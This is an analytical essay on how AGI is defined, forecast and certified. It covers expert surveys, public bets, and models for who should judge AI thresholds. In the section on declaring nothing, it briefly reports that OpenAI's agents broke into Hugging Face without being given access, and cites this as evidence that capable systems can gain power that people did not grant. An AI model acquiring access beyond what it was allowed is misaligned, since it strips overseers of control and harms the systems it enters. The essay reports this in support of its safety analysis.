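The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, counts AGI as having arrived when a majority of a panel of experts agrees that it exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100.

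Expert panellists can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question. They can reach a verdict even if no developer has tested its system on an old video game, and they can ignore a press release. But they still have a lot of discretion in how they interpret the word "every". One panellist might vote no because the system falls short in a single occupation, while another might overlook a few exceptions.

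The 80% is therefore the chance that more than half of a panel will come to believe AGI exists, which depends partly on who is on the panel. Suppose that 48 of 100 members believe it does. If five sceptics leave and five believers replace them, 53 members now believe it, and AGI counts as having arrived even though the technology hasn't changed. Turnover on this scale is unavoidable in a forecast that runs to 2100, because few of today's experts will live that long.

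Panellists may also influence each other. If most of them read the same few researchers, a hundred votes reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. A panel could declare AGI years late because its members had publicly committed to the view that it was far off, or years early because of widespread excitement.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They published their terms on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers, and each staked $10,000 for charity. Equal stakes suggest that each thought his chance of winning was above 50%, but not how far above.

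The test they agreed on is far tougher than Turing's five-minute game. Three judges each interview the computer and three people online, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

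A three-member committee chooses the judges. Kapor and Kurzweil, or people they appoint, have one seat each, and the two sides try to agree on the third member. If they can't, the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, appoints one. This is fairer than Metaculus's arrangement, in which one person selects the whole committee.

Three judges are few enough for luck to matter. A machine that fools 30% of judges in the long run would convince at least two out of three with probability

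3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely, but repeated attempts make one more likely.

The bet is still open, and no test under its rules is publicly known. GPT-4.5 passing as human for five minutes does not settle it, since passing for two hours with a judge who is looking for mistakes is much harder. Companies also have little commercial reason to enter, because customers mostly want a helpful assistant, while a system built to pass must hide that it answers faster and knows more than any person. Kapor could therefore win in 2029 even if AI can do most human work by then. He could also lose to a machine that imitates people well but can't do a job reliably.

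### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on their ten tasks at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. The tasks are to:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
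- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

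The last three tasks require prize-winning quality with little or no human involvement. An AI that did everything else would have completed only seven tasks, so Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of these three. The judges will have to estimate what deserves a prize, because the prize committees may never consider a machine's work, and the Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery.

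The bet has more than a year to run, and nobody has announced a verdict. Some results from September 2026 are relevant to individual tasks in it. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence about its ability to learn new games, though the benchmark's puzzles are much simpler than most commercial video games. OpenAI also said that Astra had formalised a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but one success is not enough because the bet covers arbitrary proofs.

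This list is harder to satisfy with a single trick than Kapor and Kurzweil's test, because the tasks have little in common. But it doesn't match the usual idea of human-level ability either. Brundage could lose the bet even if an AI could do most office jobs by the end of 2027, because the list includes tasks that hardly any office workers could do, such as writing a prize-winning novel or screenplay.

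## How far do definitions move forecasts?

A change in wording can move a forecast of advanced AI by more than half a century, even when respondents have the same expertise and information. But forecasters who share a definition also disagree widely, so agreeing on what AGI means would settle only part of the argument about when it will arrive.

### Two questions that should have similar answers

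The cleanest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. According to its *FAQ*, 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to respond.

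AI Impacts randomly assigned some of the researchers to answer questions about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and others to answer questions about "full automation of labour" (FAOL). HLMI is AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so an occupation could count even if employers had not replaced any workers.

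The combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2047, and the one for FAOL reached 50% in 2116. (AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so these dates are not simply the middle researcher's answer.)

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers can't plausibly explain why the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The definitions don't justify the gap either. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

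The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), found a similar gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the survey's dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, well over a year before publication. The response rate was 10%, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list.

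| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap | Years until FAOL divided by years until HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but only because both dates came closer. In each survey, the researchers expected to wait about four times as long for FAOL as for HLMI (last column), which suggests that they still treat the two questions differently. The ratio also roughly holds at lower probabilities. In 2023, the combined forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, 4 and 14 years away.

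The first survey, in 2016, also showed this gap. Its combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years for FAOL. The two figures come from different calculations, so their ratio isn't comparable with those in the table.

Nobody has fully explained the gap. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why it is so large, but think that differences in definitions and question format may contribute. For example, the FAOL group first estimated when machines could take over several particular occupations, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. "Task" may also suggest something small, like folding laundry, while "occupation" suggests years of training and responsibility for the result.

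Another difference is that AI Impacts told the HLMI group to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", according to its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* This assumption could make HLMI look closer, but it would explain most of the gap only if researchers thought a war or economic collapse was very likely.

Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so none had to notice the inconsistency. Asking the same people both questions together would test whether the gap remains.

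The difference in wording in the 2023 survey shifted the forecast date by 69 years. By comparison, the HLMI date moved 12 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier over the same period, however, so the size of the change in researchers' views also depends on which question is used.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers from 2023 into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them is reasonable if the two questions are imperfect measurements of the same belief. It also stops anyone from picking whichever date suits their argument, but the result is no longer a forecast of either event as the surveyed researchers understood it.

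### The latest dates and their targets

Other forecasters give dates between 2028 and 2050, for targets that differ from HLMI and from one another. The Metaculus dates come from Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026. The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which is based on a survey in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records of predicting events.

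| Forecasters | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI": one system does four set tasks, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system": four harder tasks, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of a panel agrees that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
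| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | FAOL | 2098 |

The two Metaculus questions probably attract many of the same people, so most of the four-year difference between them presumably comes from the targets. Comparisons between organisations are harder to interpret because both the target and the forecasters change. The institute's experts give a date about 18 years later than forecasters on Metaculus's harder question, even though the institute's target leaves out physical work and the Metaculus question requires a robot. The experts may be more sceptical about AI, or they may think that "every" occupation is a much higher bar than four tasks.

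In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasting sites need concrete criteria, which tend to be narrower and easier to meet than broad ideas of AGI. They add that the sites may attract technologists whose views differ from those of a more representative group. Either effect would make the sites' forecast dates earlier, but the medians alone can't show how much each contributes.

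### What the panel's date of 2050 means

The panel's date looks only eight years later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, but the two dates express different probabilities. The date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Combining the two gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

or about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

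The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the chance of agreement after 2050 is spread evenly over the following 50 years, that happens in about 2062, but it happens sooner if the chance is concentrated in the years just after 2050. With an even spread, the panel's date is about 20 years later than the HLMI date, rather than eight.

The 40% is only approximate, because the expert with the middle probability may not be the one with the middle date. Suppose three panel members estimate the chance that AGI will be agreed to exist by 2050, assuming it is agreed to exist this century. Their estimates are 70%, 50% and 25%, so the middle member's conditional date is 2050.

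| Chances of agreement before 2100 | Overall chances by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 95%, 40% | 56%, 47.5%, 10% | 47.5% |
| 40%, 95%, 80% | 28%, 47.5%, 20% | 28% |

Both rows have a median of 80% for agreement before 2100 and a median conditional date of 2050, but the median overall chance by 2050 is 47.5% in one and 28% in the other. To calculate the overall median correctly, the institute would have to multiply each expert's chance of agreement before 2100 by the same expert's conditional chance by 2050, then take the median of the results.

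The panel's date also includes the time experts need to agree. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2043, and thinks most of the panel will take seven years to accept it, should answer 2050, but could answer 2043 if asked when the system will exist. AI Impacts asks about the technology itself, so part of the difference between its dates and the panel's may come from the expected delay in agreement.

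### Forecasters who share a definition still disagree

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI dates. They separate three stages that people often confuse: a system with the ability exists, organisations use it, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories, for example, adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The review acknowledges that software can spread much faster.

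The review does not estimate how much of the disagreement each cause explains. One way to check its conclusion is to look at forecasters who answered the same question.

A good example is whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%. People can quibble about how much human help is allowed, but mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof. A difference of 51 percentage points must therefore mostly reflect what the experts believe about AI. (OpenAI has since announced a proposed solution to one of the problems, which may have changed their minds.)

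Forecasters also disagree about the speed of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised their estimate to 18%. Much of their doubt therefore seems to be about whether AI will get that good soon, which is a disagreement about facts.

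Interviews show the same pattern. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants used terms such as "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in fairly similar ways but disagreed greatly about when one would happen and how fast it would be.

A shared definition can still leave room for interpretation. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

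Some researchers think AGI already exists, which Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets as a sign of continuing disagreement about AGI's definition and maturity. That is plausible, since "a wide range" and "well-trained" are loose terms, and a disagreement about whether AGI exists today can't be only about future progress. But the researchers also disagreed about the technology, with 52.4% saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

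Some of the spread may come from careless answers. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but only 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient for it. At least three people must therefore have said that AGI exists without agreeing that current methods are sufficient to build it. That is too few to invalidate the survey, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences.

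The share of disagreement that comes from definitions depends on which forecasts one compares. The two Metaculus medians are about four years apart. In November 2025, the middle half of Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI alone spanned six and a half years, from December 2025 to June 2032. That range includes each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as the differences between forecasters. Still, it suggests that for these two questions, agreeing on a definition would reduce uncertainty less than knowing how fast AI will improve. The wording matters far more for HLMI and FAOL.

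### When a date loses its definition

The RAND review shows how easily a forecast date can be attached to the wrong definition. Sarma and colleagues use the trend towards earlier dates to argue that governments should prepare for a range of AI futures, including ones in which AGI arrives soon. Their summary correctly connects the survey's date of 2047 with machines that outperform people at every task. But a later chapter describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is wording from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, not the one that produced the 2047 date.

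A machine that matched an ordinary worker in 60% of professions would meet the older definition but fall well short of AI Impacts'. An official who read only the later chapter would think researchers expected the much easier target to be met in 2047, when they had given that date for the harder one. The official might then wait too long to prepare, which is the mistake the review is meant to prevent.

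The review also misdescribes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although AI Impacts had told researchers to ignore adoption. Both questions are about the first of the review's three stages, but the error makes the 69-year gap look like the time society would need to put the technology to use. The distinction between the stages is still useful, though this gap is not evidence for it.

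Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it. The researchers say they corrected mistakes in the models' drafts, including confusion between distinct concepts, but they seem to have missed these two.

News coverage often leaves out the definition. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* replaces "every task better and more cheaply" with "human-level intelligence". AI Impacts' reanalysis found that the HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than the FAOL dates. AI Impacts itself gave the HLMI date in its 2022 summary and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

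A forecast can also be misread when the wording of its question is dropped. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after criticism. An expert who is certain that 23 of 100 members will choose "rapid" would answer 23% but see no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

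These details matter to anyone using a forecast to plan. Portfolio points out that the date determines how long governments and developers have to solve safety problems. By the latest survey's forecasts, they have 18 years from the end of 2024 until HLMI and 74 until FAOL.

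## Who should judge: developers, experts, officials or the public?

No group is well placed to judge alone whether an AI system has crossed a threshold. A judge needs access to the system, the expertise to interpret the results, and independence from anyone who gains from the verdict. The judge also needs legitimacy, meaning that the people affected have reason to accept its authority. Developers have the most access but the least independence, and the opposite is true of the public.

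| Judge | Access | Competence | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full, including unreleased models | High on their own systems | Low | Low |
| Outside experts | Whatever the developer or the law allows | High in their own field | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Limited, since nobody elected them |
| Officials | Strong if a law lets them demand records | Uneven, so they lean on experts | Free of the company, but not of politics | High where voters and courts can hold them to account |
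| The public | None unless somebody provides it | Low without a briefing | High if chosen at random | High if the sample represents those affected |

The best argument for letting developers judge is that nobody else can test a model so thoroughly before its release. Critics usually object that developers will be slow to admit danger, but developers also have a reason to announce AGI too soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and that part of their valuation may rest on those promises. The same company can therefore be biased towards declaring that it has reached AGI and against declaring a threshold crossed when that would delay a product.

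Officials can demand answers and impose fines, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. But governments have interests too. Aguilera Briones warns that moving control of a definition from a foreign laboratory to a domestic ministry or a favoured national company only changes who has captured it. He wants to let courts review such definitions and affected groups contest them.

### Economists who date recessions

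The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end, though no law gives it this job. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* describes it as the arbiter economists generally accept, and the US government publishes no rival list of dates.

Since 1978 a committee of macroeconomists has chosen the business cycle dates. NBER's president appoints the members after consulting the chairs of the committee and of the board (NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*). Robert Hall chaired the committee for its first 46 years. Kristin Forbes of MIT, a recent member, had previously helped set interest rates at the Bank of England and served on the White House Council of Economic Advisers (NBER's *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee*).

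The committee defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme result on one of these three criteria can partly make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 downturn, for example, lasted only two months, but the committee called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread. Members look mainly at six indicators measured monthly, including employment, income and industrial production, and give them no fixed weights. They reject the popular rule that a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling output, under which the 2001 downturn would not have qualified.

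The committee is deliberately slow. Its members wait until they have no doubt and until statisticians have revised their figures. For the six recessions since 1980, it took a median of seven months to announce that a recession had begun and 15 months to announce that it had ended. In 1991 and 2020, the recession was already over when the committee announced its start. Jeffrey Frankel, a member, reported in *NBER Committee Holds Off Declaring Recession's 2009 End Until It is Sure* that the committee met in April 2010 and declined to name an end date. That September, it settled on June 2009. It has never had to change a date it announced.

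Romer and Romer, two economists who sat on the committee, argue in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019) that it should look for rising slack, meaning idle workers and unused capacity, instead of falling activity. They also want statistical models to have a larger role, though not to replace judgement.

The judgement is difficult when measures conflict. When the committee decided in July 2003 that the 2001 recession had ended, output had grown 4.0% from its low point, but employment had not begun to recover. Members gave priority to output because it was the broadest measure. Anyone judging whether a system is AGI would face the same difficulty with a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at remembering last week's conversation.

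### Banks that rule on defaults

A credit default swap is a contract, much like insurance, in which the seller pays the buyer if a named company or government suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy. Until 2009, each buyer had to notify its own seller of the event, and one disputed notice could delay a whole chain of payments. Since then, five regional committees have decided for the whole market whether a credit event has occurred.

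The voters are firms that trade these contracts. Most regions currently have 11, according to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026). Eight are banks, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and three are investment firms: Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO.

Credit derivatives determinations committees decide whether a default has occurred by applying a long set of written definitions. They may use only evidence that is public or that they can publish, so they may be unable to declare a default that has happened. Certain decisions need 80% of the votes cast. If a committee falls short, the question goes to three outside experts, whose decision is binding. Four questions had gone to outside experts by the time of *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review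 for ISDA, the industry's trade association.

The committees are much faster than the economists. Of 142 questions over five years, they answered about 20% within a week and 57% within 30 days, though a few took months.

The main criticism is that members rule on questions that affect their own money. The legal scholar Dan Awrey wrote in 2015 that dealers might "vote their book", meaning pick whichever answer pays them. The committees tightened their conflict-of-interest rules in 2016. The people the reviewers asked broadly agreed that the decisions were generally right, although many of them sat on the committees. The reviewers still called the conflict of interest the system's greatest risk, because traders must also be able to see that members' financial interests played no part in the decisions. Most of the regulators they spoke to named it as their main concern.

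One of the reviewers' suggestions was to add three independent members, perhaps retired judges, who could together block an 80% majority. With the 12 voters at the time, the three could not quite have done so, because the other 12 would have held exactly 80% of the 15 votes. With today's 11 voters, the others would hold 11 of 14 votes, or 79%, and the three could block a majority.

The industry chose a milder reform. According to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee* (2025), a separate governance committee now writes the rules, which the default committees used to amend themselves. It must consult the public before changing them and may not make any change that could affect a live case. However, ten of the 11 firms that now vote on defaults were also on the governance committee's initial list of members. They have to send different people to each. The market rejected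 a proposal for independent auditors to check how members handle conflicts of interest.

### What AI could borrow from them

The recession committee is a reasonable model for deciding whether AGI has arrived, if the answer is mainly for the historical record. The exact week then matters little, so the judges can wait for the evidence to settle. The same process would be too slow for a safety threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring it Critical in cybersecurity, and a committee that took seven months would still be deliberating months after the release.

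Access to data is a more serious obstacle. The economists work largely from figures that government statisticians publish, which no company hoping for a particular verdict can withhold. Most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model comes from its developer, so an AI panel with equally distinguished members would be much weaker if it had no right to see the developer's records.

The default committees are a more useful model for contracts and safety rules. Any party to a relevant contract can submit a question to them, although a minimum number of members must agree to consider it. The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement included no similar way to submit questions to its panel. An AI panel could let a customer, a regulator or a company's own staff ask whether a model has crossed a threshold.

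Developers could also easily copy the ban on changing rules during a live case by promising not to revise a threshold between the first test of a model and the decision about it. Under that promise, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard at the last minute in 2025 and would have had to wait for the next model.

The way the default committees choose members would not transfer well to AI. Banks often buy and sell the same kind of protection, so a ruling that helps one member may hurt another, whereas AI companies would mostly share an interest in light rules. Publishing all the evidence would not work either, because the best proof that a model can break into a browser is a working attack that others could use.

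Defaults are also more clear-cut than AI abilities. The reviewers thought lawyers should judge defaults because the work mainly involves applying written definitions to established facts. In AI, most of the work is establishing the facts, which requires people who know how to get a model to perform at its best.

### A framework for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes to examine the definition of AGI before anyone argues about the system. His framework has four steps:

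1. Write down the definition, who proposed it and what it counts as success.
2. Rate it low, partial or high on each of five questions, with written reasons. Could competent people agree on the result of a test? Does the definition fix a broad range of tasks in advance, or require success on unfamiliar ones? Does it state whether the system must act on its own? Is the standard of comparison exact? Will results remain comparable over time?
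3. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who may revise the rule.
4. Apply the competing definitions to the claim and see which of them would confirm it.

He does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the weak points. These are his results:

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Exact comparison | Stable |
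|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" (his composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

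Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. He had put this claim together from many arguments made between 2023 and 2025. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only the first definition could confirm it, and only if its supporters chose favourable tasks. The charter gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the other three definitions did not confirm the claim.

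This is a good way to expose a vague claim, but it probably could not have settled a real dispute. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in November 2025 and Microsoft had objected. If the contract still used the charter's wording, the framework would have shown the panel that the wording didn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, what it may cost or how much supervision is allowed. The panel would then have had to fill those gaps, and each choice would have favoured one company. The framework would have been more useful in 2019, when the two companies were writing the contract.

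The ratings also can't be used to choose between two good definitions. The last two rows of the table have identical ratings, yet a model could get nearly full marks on Chollet's puzzles and zero for long-term memory on the other scale. Aguilera Briones accepts this, since his framework doesn't certify any system or settle which definition should govern. He also designed it for public verdicts on AGI. He notes that a definition meant to trigger early safety measures should tolerate more false alarms, so its users would weigh the five questions differently.

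### What the public could decide

Aguilera Briones objects that existing arrangements, from company safety policies to the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, give the people affected no role in certifying or revising thresholds. This applies to whole countries. The 19 Latin American countries in an index he cites will mostly live with thresholds that others wrote. They produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI.

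He doesn't expect such countries to write their own. A government could adopt a foreign standard but keep enough expertise to dispute it and refuse later revisions, or join the bodies that set it. He argues that this expertise costs less than computing power, which seems right. He also discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments took up the idea.

Two methods could involve ordinary people more directly. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss the issue to see how their opinions change.

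AI companies have tried related exercises on how chatbots should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and roughly half of the resulting list overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written itself. The same year, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.

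Both exercises show that people without technical training can give usable answers about values. Neither was about a capability threshold, however, and no citizens' assembly or deliberative poll on one is publicly known. A random sample of citizens could judge how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, but not whether Astra's attack on a browser was realistic.

That judgement can change the decision. If an assembly considers a late declaration 19 times as harmful as an early one, rather than nine times, the developer should act when the probability of danger reaches 5%, rather than 10%. A model that experts put at 7% would then need safeguards. At present the developer makes both the value judgement and the probability estimate, and usually publishes neither as a number.

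The main weakness of this division is that whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. An assembly that hears mostly about cyberattacks will probably choose a different ratio from one that hears mostly about delayed medicines. Developers and their critics would both need a say in the briefing.

### The case for declaring nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should wait for a declaration of AGI, because AGI is not an event. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world almost at once. In their view, no particular level of ability stands out as the threshold for AGI, and new abilities affect the economy only as firms build products, train staff and reorganise, which they expect to take decades.

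They also argue that every kind of AGI definition fails. Definitions based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world more than the system, so nobody can test them in a laboratory. Definitions based on how a system works inside are very hard to check, and those based on test scores encourage developers to train for the test. They conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, much as the recession committee identifies recessions, and that a company's announcement that it has built AGI should change nothing for businesses or governments.

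The claim that a declaration would have no consequences was not quite true when it was published in 2025, because a declaration could still have changed Microsoft's rights. The claim has been closer to true since April 2026.

Their argument about danger has held up less well. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people choose to give it, and infer that no level of capability makes losing control inevitable. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had given them access. A system that is good enough at hacking can gain some power that people didn't give it, so its capability matters to anyone who has to contain it.

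Other critics object to the influence of the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that a shared label creates an illusion of consensus and lets researchers put off deciding what they are trying to build. The paper recommends specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that people define AGI to suit their own finances, and that promises of it help executives attract public money and avoid accountability. One of their examples is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had passed. They advise readers to ask which social problems a speaker is using AGI to cover up. That is a sensible question about motives, but a self-interested speaker can still be right about what a system can do.

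In response to this line of argument, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, says a vague destination can be clear from afar and become disputed as people get close. Travellers 200 miles from the mountains can agree on which direction they lie. They may argue in the foothills about whether they have arrived, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about the direction.

The history of the term fits this well. In 2018 people could understand from "AGI" what OpenAI hoped to build, but by 2026 the term was too vague for them to judge whether OpenAI had built it. Irving's reply is a good defence of using the word for research plans and long-range forecasts. It doesn't support contracts or laws that take effect when AGI arrives, because that is when he expects the disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree with him on that practical point.

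### Several lines instead of one

One alternative is to replace AGI with narrower thresholds, each tied to one decision. AI Snake Oil itself supports early warning of AI capable of rapid self-improvement, and notes that definitions of AGI don't capture this capability, because AGI and rapid self-improvement could each come without the other. Each threshold could then have a judge suited to it.

| Decision | What to measure | Suitable judge |
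|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model's hacking abilities | Success against well-defended targets without human help | Outside testers, with an official who can order safeguards |
| Prepare for AI that speeds up its own development | A sustained rise in the pace of AI progress | Evaluators with access to company records |
| Support displaced workers | Jobs and wages in exposed occupations | Government statisticians |
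| End a payment between two companies | A date or a sum of money | An accountant |
| Record when AGI arrived | Agreed broad tests, looking back | A committee of academics with time to wait |

Narrow thresholds are easier to test and to dispute, and a mistake about one doesn't affect the others. But having more thresholds creates more chances for a false alarm. If a harmless model is given five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Making every test less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but dangerous models would pass more often. It is better to repeat the test that raised the alarm.

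A list of narrow thresholds also covers only the dangers its authors thought of and chose to keep. OpenAI's list, for example, no longer includes persuasion. A model might also be dangerous because it combines hacking, deception and planning, even if it stays just below the threshold for each. A broad measure such as training compute can help by prompting outsiders to look for abilities nobody had listed.
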